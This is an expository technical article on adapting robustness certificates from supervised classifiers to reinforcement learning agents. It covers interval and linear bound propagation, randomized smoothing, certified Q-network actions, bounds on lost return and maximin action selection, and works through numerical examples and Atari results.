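# Transferring robustness certificates from supervised classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

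## What a classifier's certificate says and what an agent still lacks

A robustness certificate is a checkable bound on a neural network's output that holds for every input in a stated set, usually all inputs within a small distance of the one the network received. Researchers first developed certificates for classifiers, networks that assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. A classifier's certificate guarantees that every input in the set gets the same label. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take in a game, a simulation or the physical world. Many agents choose their actions with the same kind of neural network, so the same small changes to the input can mislead them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to adapt certificates from classifiers to agents.

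A classifier's robustness certificate does not transfer directly to an agent. A classifier that lacks a certificate for some input can decline to answer and let a person or another system handle it, but an agent has to act at every step, and its action affects what it observes afterward.

### Adversarial perturbations and the question a certificate answers

The problem came to light in image recognition, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify every image they tried by searching for a change too small for a person to notice and adding it to the image. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes found this way, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly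 readable.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way small changes add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average magnitude of the weights is m. An adversary who can change each input by up to ε can shift the sum by εmn by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. For a 224-by-224 color image, which has 150,528 input values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01 give a shift of about 10.5, although no value changes by even one percent of its range. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network tested in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

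A defender who wants a guarantee against such changes first has to specify a threat model, which states what an adversary may change, by how much, when, and with what knowledge. The usual threat model allows any perturbation of size at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single input number may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. These norms are convenient, but they leave out changes such as rotating an image. The perturbation set contains every possible value of the true input, and here it is a ball of radius ε. The defender sees only the observed input, so they center the ball on it. The true input lies in this ball as long as the adversary changed it by at most ε.

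The certificate has to show that the label stays the same for every point in that ball, which trying out attacks cannot do. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, failed to change the network's label, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

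Exact answers are possible but can take a lot of computation. For networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind in this literature, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a blow-up in running time in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that one exact solver of the time could need a few hours for a single input to a network of 300 hidden neurons. Most practical certificates are therefore sound but not complete. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats the certificate as a yes-or-no rule. A yes means that the label is constant over the whole ball, while a no means only that the proof did not go through, so the input may or may not be vulnerable. After a no, the system can abstain or flag that the decision may be sensitive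 to changes in the input.

A certificate guarantees less than the word "certified" suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but does not establish that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. A classifier that returned the same class for everything would receive a certificate at every point. An altered image can also receive one if it is misclassified and far enough from the decision boundary.

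### Bound propagation

One of the two main ways to obtain a certificate is to pass the whole perturbation set through the network at once, computing guaranteed limits on every neuron's value. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the centers μ of the incoming intervals to Wμ + b and their half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The next operation is usually a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Because this function never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new limits. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. If the predicted class's lower limit at the output exceeds every other class's upper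 limit, no perturbation in the set can change the label.

Interval bounds can be very loose because, according to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024), they ignore the dependencies between neurons. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1.

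Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. Weng and colleagues sort the ReLUs by the limits l and u on their input z. If l is at least zero, the unit is active and returns z. If u is at most zero, it is inactive and returns zero. Both cases are already linear. When l < 0 < u the unit is undecided, and two parallel lines enclose it:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Replacing every undecided unit with these lines and working backward from the output gives two linear functions of the input that bound the entire network from above and below. The minimum of a linear function a·x + c over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ has the closed form a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. On small networks, this method certified distances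 within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. The best slope depends on the network, and linear bounds can be looser than plain intervals. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) traces this looseness to a popular rule that picks the slope that minimizes the area between the two lines, which is a sensible heuristic but comes with no guarantee. Loose bounds are still sound, so the certificate checker in *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, recomputes the bounds and accepts a certificate whose bounds are looser than its own, but requires further proof if they are tighter.

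Stronger verifiers optimize the slopes, then split undecided units into their two linear cases and bound each case separately. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2026. The organizers' report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification an open problem.

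The share of inputs that can be certified depends heavily on ε, even for networks trained specifically to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Gowal and colleagues could certify a correct label for about 32% of test images in 2018, when each color value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. The best entry in a comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reaches 40.39% at the same ε, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255, the top figure is 65.08%. Anyone building a system that acts on such certificates should therefore expect frequent flags for uncertified inputs.

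### Randomized smoothing and abstention

The other main method, randomized smoothing, needs no access to the network's internals. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the class that f gives most often. A small shift of x changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot change much.

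Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this exact. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability that f returns the leading class under the noise, and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other class. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which the proof covers the decision. Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) about −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. If f agreed with itself more often, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R would rise to 1.16.

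The proof uses the worst-case f consistent with these probabilities. With two classes, its boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the perturbation δ. Moving the noise distribution by δ toward that plane lowers the leading class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because f could be this worst-case classifier, the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee robustness in a larger ball.

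The exact probabilities are unknown in practice, so the procedure estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. If the limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Large radii take many samples to certify. A radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000, even when the classifier assigns every noisy copy to the same class.

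Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes less computation, but the procedure can also abstain. On ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can try to cause abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. Abstention is worse for a moving vehicle than for a photo-labeling service, where it may be only a nuisance.

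Smoothing scales to far larger networks than bound propagation, but its certified accuracy on hard problems is also modest. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

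### Worst-case flags and uncertainty flags

A missing certificate is a worst-case warning that some input in the perturbation set may change the decision. Many deployed systems instead base their warnings on a statistical estimate of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the top class or disagreement among several networks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) says that higher uncertainty should go together with a higher chance of misclassification. That relationship describes averages over data, so it guarantees nothing about the worst-case input in the perturbation set.

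A certificate and an uncertainty check can disagree in either direction. A correct and confident prediction can lack a certificate because some unlikely input nearby would change it. An attacked input can easily pass an uncertainty check; Goodfellow and colleagues measured an average confidence of 97.6% on adversarial digits. An adversary can also attack the uncertainty estimate itself. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) leaves every predicted label unchanged but moves correct predictions closer to the decision boundary and wrong ones farther from it. Since it never has to cross the boundary, it works with smaller perturbations than an ordinary attack. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), the system then rejects more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and a user who looks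 only at the labels notices nothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues provide an intermediate guarantee. They use conformal calibration to bound how often the system wrongly approves an input on average over future inputs, but this does not guarantee anything about a particular input. Unless an agent's flag has a worst-case guarantee, the absence of an alarm is evidence that the input looks ordinary, but does not prove anything about the agent's decision.

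### States, observations and attacks on agents

At each step t of a reinforcement learning problem, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it turns an observation into an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, may give later rewards less weight. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in the episode.

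Many agents work with Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, write it as

Q(s, a) = E[ r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{T−t}r_T | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

In practice, a neural network estimates the value of each action. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, takes in the observation and outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The network looks like a classifier with actions in place of classes, and this resemblance makes it attractive to transfer certificates from classifiers to agents.

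In the textbook setting, the agent observes the state itself. An observation attack changes what the agent observes but not the underlying state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized this threat model. An adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a perturbation set B(s). The agent picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the reward and next state still depend on s. For example, a car may drive into a wall because a GPS error gives it the wrong position. The model also covers worst-case measurement error, so it applies even without a human attacker.

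In this model, the adversary can alter the agent's observations but not properties of the environment, such as the mass of the robot or the friction of the road. The model also differs from the standard treatment of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process. There, observation errors follow fixed probabilities and are not chosen to do harm.

Any later guarantee depends on how the threat model limits perturbations across input components and over time. Inputs to an agent often mix units, such as those of a position, an angle and a torque, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives each component its own limit, whereas work on images usually uses one ε for all pixels. Everett and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, allow a fresh perturbation of limited size at each step, while Li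 and colleagues put a single limit on the whole sequence of perturbations. The same number therefore means different things in the two settings. Under the ℓ2 norm, a limit of 0.5 per step over 100 steps corresponds to a total budget of 5.

Agents proved as easy to mislead as classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports attacks on policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms, and all were vulnerable to differing degrees. Defenses were harder to transfer. The standard defense for classifiers is to train on attacked inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite an early attempt to do the same for Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. It raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5.

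They also proved that the usual aim, a policy that is best in every state at once, may be impossible under the strongest observation attack, because a policy that does better in one state does worse in another. Without an adversary, such a policy always exists. In their three-state toy environment, the adversary misreports each state as another one. The policy that would be optimal without the attack gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

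### A worked example

Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle and can either go straight or take a detour. Its network has learned these Q-values, where s is the distance to the obstacle:

Q(straight) = −0.2 + 3 ReLU(s − 0.7)

Q(detour) = 0.4 + 0.1s

Going straight is slightly bad when the obstacle is close and gets better the farther away it is. The detour is worth about the same at any distance. The sensor reads s = 1.0. At that distance, going straight is worth −0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.7 and the detour is worth 0.5, so the robot would go straight.

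The reading may be off by up to ε = 0.5, however, so the true distance may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The input to the ReLU, z = s − 0.7, lies between l = −0.2 and u = 0.8, so the ReLU may be active or inactive. Both bounding lines have slope 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The lower line, 0.8z, reaches its minimum of −0.16 at z = −0.2, so Q(straight) is at least −0.2 + 3 × (−0.16) = −0.68. The upper line, 0.8(z + 0.2), reaches its maximum of 0.8 at z = 0.8, so Q(straight) is at most −0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.2. The detour's value is linear in s, so its limits are exact.

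| Action | Value at s = 1.0 | Linear bounds over the set | Exact range over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.7 | −0.68 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Plain intervals do better than linear bounds here. The ReLU never returns less than zero, so interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of −0.2. The area-minimizing rule would set the lower line's slope to 1 and give −0.8, the loosest result. Splitting the ReLU into its two cases also gives −0.2.

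To certify the decision, the verifier would need a lower limit for straight above the detour's upper limit of 0.55, but the lower limit is −0.68. A sharper test bounds the difference between the two Q-values directly, since both depend on the same s. With the same lines, this puts the worst-case lead of straight over the detour at −1.13, compared with −1.23 from subtracting the separate limits. The lead is still negative, so the verifier flags the decision. Tighter bounds would not change this, because at a true distance of 0.5, straight is worth −0.2 and the detour 0.45.

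### From the flag to an action

For a classifier the work could end here. Everett and colleagues name three differences that keep it from ending here for an agent.

The most obvious gap is that a certificate does not choose an action. Certification methods for classifiers leave the decision unchanged and report how sensitive it is, and most papers on them do not discuss what to do when the decision is too sensitive. Smoothing is a partial exception because it replaces the classifier with a different one, but it can still abstain, which would leave an agent without an action. If an agent abstained in 1% of cases, the lowest rate among the ImageNet runs, it would still have no action at about ten steps of a 1,000-step episode.

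Wrong actions also differ in how much harm they do. The usual score for a classifier assumes one right label per input and counts every wrong label the same. An agent has no such list of right actions, so one can rank its actions only by their effects, and a poor action may waste a little time or wreck the robot. This seems to be more a difference in common practice than in principle, since missing a tumor is also worse than raising a false alarm. But reinforcement learning already has a scale for comparing actions, the Q-value.

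The third difference, that actions change future inputs, is the hardest to address. A classifier's error doesn't affect the next image, but a wrong action moves the agent into a different state, where it receives different observations and may err again. Everett and colleagues rely on the Q-value here too, because it includes expected future reward, and they present this as only a first step toward handling the feedback. Their caution is warranted, because a Q-value learned from clean observations estimates what happens if the agent receives correct observations from the next step on, and an adversary who attacks at this step may well attack at the next.

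Researchers have tried to make agents robust in five ways. Some certify each action, proving at every step that no allowed perturbation could have changed the agent's choice. Others let the choice change, but have the agent take the action with the best worst-case outcome across all the states it might be in. Others prove a lower bound on the return for the whole episode under attack, even if the attack changes individual actions. A system can also respond to a flag by switching to a simpler controller, stopping, or handing control to a human. Finally, engineers can verify the controller together with a model of its environment to prove that the combined system never reaches an unsafe state.

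## Certifying that the action does not change

The most direct transfer is to certify every action. If the proof succeeds at every step, the attack has no effect. The agent's first action is the one it would have taken without the attack, so the reward and next state are also the same or, in a random environment, have the same probabilities. The same reasoning applies to each later action until the episode ends. This argument requires neither a model of the environment nor accurate Q-values. It also covers an adversary that remembers the whole episode and plans ahead, as long as each perturbation stays within the set.

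### The worst case for a fixed policy

To measure how much an attack can reduce the agent's performance when actions do change, Zhang and colleagues use their model of observation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. They assume the adversary shows the agent the same false observation every time it is in a given state.

A policy's worst-case value Ṽ(s) is its expected return from s when the adversary does as much harm as it can. It satisfies

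Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here ŝ is the false observation, R is the reward, and p gives the probability of each next state s′. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to Ṽ, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the adversary, attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the actions are false observations and the reward is the agent's loss, so a deterministic best attack exists.

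Finding the best policy against such attacks is harder, as their three-state example shows. The agent can stay or move to the next state in a cycle. It earns a reward of 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in states 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other.

| Policy | Worst-case value in state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
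| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Some transition probabilities printed in the paper's appendix conflict with its rewards, but these values fit the rewards. Without an attack, the best policy is worth 100 in every state. Under attack, every deterministic policy does worse than the random one in at least one of the three states. In an ordinary problem, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one in every state.

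The example also shows why no policy can be best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 in states 2 and 3, so it would always have to stay there. It would also have to earn more than 0 in state 1, so it would sometimes have to move when in state 1. The adversary could then lower the value of states 2 and 3 below 100 by reporting state 1 whenever the agent was in either of them. The proof covers only policies that use the current observation alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies with memory.

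An action certificate avoids this difficulty because it concerns a policy that already exists. If the certificate holds in every state the policy can reach, the policy's worst-case value equals its ordinary value.

### Certifying a Q-network's choice

Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at s. For every other action a, bound propagation gives an upper limit on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s). If no limit is above zero, a* keeps the highest Q-value throughout the set. In an experiment, the researcher can center the set on the true state s, while a deployed agent has to center it on the observation.

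Zhang and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, with agents trained to keep the same top action across the whole perturbation set. The adversary could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range, or one brightness level. The rewards under attack below come from a gradient-based attack with 50 steps per frame.

| Game | Actions with a certificate | Average reward, no attack | Average reward, under attack |
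|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235.4 | 1,234.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In Pong and Freeway, the certificates covered every action in the 50 test episodes, so they prove that the adversary could not have lowered the reward in those episodes. They do not cover every possible start of the game, just as a classifier's certified accuracy covers only the images in a test set.

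Neither an ordinary deep Q-network nor an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained using gradient-based attacks instead of propagated bounds got any certificates in the four games. The second agent still scored a perfect 21 in Pong under a 10-step attack. The bounds may have been too loose to prove that its actions were stable, or its actions may have changed without doing much harm.

### Continuous actions

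A robot's action is often a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint. Almost any change in the input alters these numbers slightly, so nobody can certify that the action stays exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on how far it can move:

U(s) ≥ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖

On five simulated control tasks, their training method made these limits a few times smaller than those of the comparison agents. The guarantee is still much weaker than the one for discrete actions. A slightly different torque takes the robot to a slightly different state, so certificates computed along the original path no longer apply from the second step on. Any guarantee about reward would require bounding how the environment responds to every action within the limit. Zhang and colleagues considered this hard for all but the simplest environments, such as balancing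 a pendulum.

### Certified radii from a smoothed Q-function

Randomized smoothing yields a certificate with a different radius at each state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, replace each Q-value with its average Q̃ over many copies of the observation with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If a₁ is that action and a₂ the runner-up, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

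r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where pᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin)

can change the choice. Vmin and Vmax are the lowest and highest values the Q-network can return, so p₁ and p₂ lie between 0 and 1 and take the place of the class probabilities in the formula for classifiers. The proof uses the fact that σΦ⁻¹(pᵢ) cannot change faster than the observation does. A perturbation of length d lowers it by at most d for the top action and raises it by at most d for the runner-up, so closing the gap takes a length of at least half the gap.

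A class probability lies between 0 and 1, but the range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it from sample trajectories and clip any output outside it. The certificate holds for the clipped network even if the estimate is poor, but the radius may be smaller. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the top two averages are 0.7 and 0.5. With a range from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.131. With a range from −4.5 to 5.5, the rescaled averages p₁ and p₂ are 0.52 and 0.50, and the radius drops to 0.013. A range that is too narrow can also reduce the radius, because clipping can erase the difference between two good actions. Close values are common in reinforcement learning because an agent can often recover from one poor move.

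The averages also need confidence limits. For a classifier, the number of noisy copies that vote for a class follows a binomial distribution, which gives tight limits. A Q-value can be any number in the range, so Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any bounded quantity. For m noisy copies and an error probability α, it gives a margin of

Δ = (Vmax − Vmin) √(ln(1/α) / 2m)

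They subtract Δ from the top action's average, add it to the runner-up's, and certify the top action only if it still leads. With their settings, m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, Δ is 1.2% of the range. In the example, this shrinks the radius for the narrow range from 0.131 to 0.115. For the wide range, the lead is 2% of the range, which is less than 2Δ, so the action gets no certificate.

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is equally wide however much the 10,000 noisy values vary, even if they are all identical. At these settings, the radius cannot exceed 2.25σ, while binomial limits would allow about 3.4σ for a unanimous vote. The error probability also applies to each state separately. Keeping the chance of any false certificate in a 500-step episode below 5% would require widening the margin to about 2% of the range.

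Unlike the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed agent never abstains. At every step it takes the action with the highest average value, whether or not the certificate succeeds. The guarantee therefore holds for the exact average, but the agent acts on a sampled average, so it may still pick another action when a perturbation brings the two actions' values close together.

More noise makes the Q-function smoother but also brings the top two values closer together, so the best σ depends on the game and the agent. Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all the agents they tested in Pong, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. In Freeway, an agent trained with RadialRL, a method that minimizes a worst-case loss, reached its largest radius, 1.6, at σ = 1.

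Two Freeway agents released by Zhang and colleagues reached radii above 2.0 at σ = 4. One was the agent trained against gradient-based attacks, for which bound propagation had certified nothing. Changing all 100,800 values of a raw game frame by one brightness level gives a perturbation of length 1.25, so a radius of 2.0 covers everything the adversary could do in the earlier test. This shows how much the certification rate can depend on the method, though it does not prove that the original agent was stable, because smoothing changes the policy. The agents lost little reward even though the noise had a standard deviation of four times the full brightness range. This suggests that playing Freeway well requires little detail from the screen, which makes large radii easier to get.

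### How the radius changes during a game of Pong

In Pong, the certified radius rises and falls with each point. Wu and colleagues examined two rallies that the agent won, each about 80 frames long, and found nearly the same pattern in both. The radius is small while the ball flies toward the opponent. It grows gradually after the opponent returns the ball and rises quickly as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and bounces back. The radius drops sharply when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen.

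Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each move matters. When the ball is close, a wrong move loses the point, so the best action's Q-value is far above the rest. When the ball is far away or gone, all moves are worth about the same, and a tiny perturbation can change which one has the highest Q-value. So in this game, certificates are missing mostly where a different action would do the least harm. This depends on accurate Q-values, because a network that wrongly rated two actions as equal would have a small radius even when the choice mattered.

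### From stable actions to return

If some actions can change, one can try to bound the loss by how much the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues use the total variation distance D between the action probabilities at the true state and at a false observation. It is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of actions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Their theorem states that for every state s,

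V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax · D

where V is the value without an attack, Rmax the largest absolute reward in one step, and D the largest distance for any state and any allowed observation of it.

The constant is slightly too small. The proof builds on a result that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived to limit how much return an agent can lose when training updates its policy. Their bound has two terms. The first, which covers differences in immediate reward, carries a factor 1/(1 − γ), and Zhang and colleagues leave it out. With the factor restored, the constant is

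2Rmax/(1 − γ) + 2γRmax/(1 − γ)² = 2Rmax/(1 − γ)²

A small example with γ = 0.5 shows that the theorem fails as printed. In a good state, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while the wrong action gives −1 and moves it permanently to a bad state, where the reward is −1 at every step. The agent always takes the safe action when it observes the good state, but takes the wrong action 1% of the time when it observes the bad state. An adversary that always reports the bad state lowers the value of the good state from 2 to 1.921. This loss of 0.079 exceeds the printed bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

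At a discount of 0.99, the error hardly matters, since the printed constant is 19,802 Rmax and the corrected one is 20,000 Rmax. A bigger problem is that both constants are large. With rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, every return lies between −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 Rmax. The bound falls below this trivial limit only if D is below 0.01. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the limit, D must be at most 0.001, so no false observation may shift the probability of any action by more than 0.1 percentage points.

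If a robot's policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, a D below 0.01 means that a perturbation can move the average action by at most 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. For a Q-network that always takes the top action, D is 0 if no perturbation changes the action in any state and 1 otherwise, so the bound is either zero or a hundred times larger than any possible loss.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use the same printed constant and acknowledge that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic. Like Achiam and colleagues in the original result, they also average the policy change over the states the agent visits, so a large change in a rarely visited state adds little to the bound. Averaging tightens the bound, but not enough for an agent like the one in BankHeist. If 1.6% of its visited states lacked a certificate, the averaged bound at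 a discount of 0.99 would be 320 Rmax, still more than the largest possible loss.

### What one uncertified step can do

A single step without a certificate can undermine the certificates at the other steps. If the adversary changes the action there, the agent may reach states that it never visited in the test episode, where nobody has checked its actions. One wrong action can also end an episode, however stable the earlier actions were. In a deterministic environment, the whole trajectory is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only for perturbations within the smallest radius along it. In Pong, that smallest radius occurs when the agent's moves matter least.

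One could still try every action that the adversary might cause at the uncertified steps. With m possible actions at each of n such steps, there are mⁿ combinations (Zhang and colleagues print nᵐ, with the letters swapped). At BankHeist's rate, a 1,000-step episode has 16 uncertified steps, and two possible actions at each give 65,536 trajectories. At RoadRunner's rate, it has 525 uncertified steps and about 10¹⁵⁸ trajectories. Changed actions may also lead to further uncertified states, which add more trajectories. Wu and colleagues certify reward by searching the tree of possible trajectories with pruning.

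However, many of these trajectories may end just as well as the original. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions lacked a certificate, yet the 50-step attack did not lower the average reward. A stronger attack might succeed, but this result fits the evidence from Pong that many changed actions have little effect on reward. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) therefore defines robustness by value instead of by action. The user sets a tolerable loss, and the method looks for the largest change in the sensor's error probabilities that keeps the worst-case loss below it. The policy's actions may change freely within that limit. Li and colleagues also don't certify individual actions, and instead certify a lower bound on the expected utility of the return.

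Even with perfect bounds, some observations cannot be certified. An agent that responds to its surroundings has to switch actions somewhere, and an allowed perturbation can move any observation within ε of the switching point to the other side. The robot approaching an obstacle is an example. If its policy took the same action at every distance within the sensor's error, that action would be certified, but it would be the worse choice at some of those distances.

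## Choosing the action with the best worst case

When an action has no certificate, the agent can compare the worst-case outcomes of its actions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) was the first paper to base this comparison on certified bounds. Its method, CARRL, leaves the weights of a trained deep Q-network unchanged and adds a step that computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the whole perturbation set. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound. Everett and colleagues later added a sub-optimality certificate, an upper bound on how far the chosen action's Q-value falls below that of the best action for the unknown true state.

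### From the observation to a decision

The agent receives an observation s_adv and knows that the true state s₀ lies within ε of it. In the worst case, action a is worth

Q_L(s_adv, a) = min over s in B(s_adv) of Q(s, a)

where B(s_adv) is the ball of radius ε around the observation. The robust-optimal action is the one with the highest Q_L. This way of choosing is a maximin rule, because it maximizes a minimum. For the robot approaching an obstacle, going straight is worth −0.2 in the worst case and the detour 0.45, so the robot takes the detour.

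The exact maximin rule changes only decisions that lack a certificate. Suppose an action is certified, meaning it has the highest Q-value at every state in the set, and let s′ be the state where its Q-value is lowest. Every other action has a lower Q-value at s′, so its minimum over the set is also lower, and the maximin rule picks the certified action.

Computing Q_L exactly takes too long for a robot that has to act in real time, so CARRL uses a lower bound, Q_l. Bound propagation gives each action a linear function of the input, A·s + Γ, that never exceeds Q(s, a) anywhere in the set. To minimize this function over the ball, write s = s_adv + ε ⊙ y, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component and y is any vector with an ℓp norm of at most 1. Then

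A·s + Γ = A·s_adv + Γ + (ε ⊙ A)·y

Only the last term depends on y. The largest value of z·y over all such y is, by definition, the dual norm ‖z‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest value is therefore −‖z‖q, which gives

Q_l(s_adv, a) = A·s_adv + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ A‖q

The agent takes the action with the highest Q_l. For going straight, A is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and Γ is −0.2 − 2.4 × 0.7 = −1.88, so Q_l is 2.4 − 1.88 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.68. For the detour, Q_l is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.45.

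Because ε is a vector here, each input has its own limit. Suppose the robot's network also took its speed as an input, with a weight of 2 in the linear function. A single ε of 0.5 for both inputs would lower the bound by a further 1.0, even if the speed measurement were exact. With separate limits, the ε for an exact speed measurement is zero, which removes this reduction.

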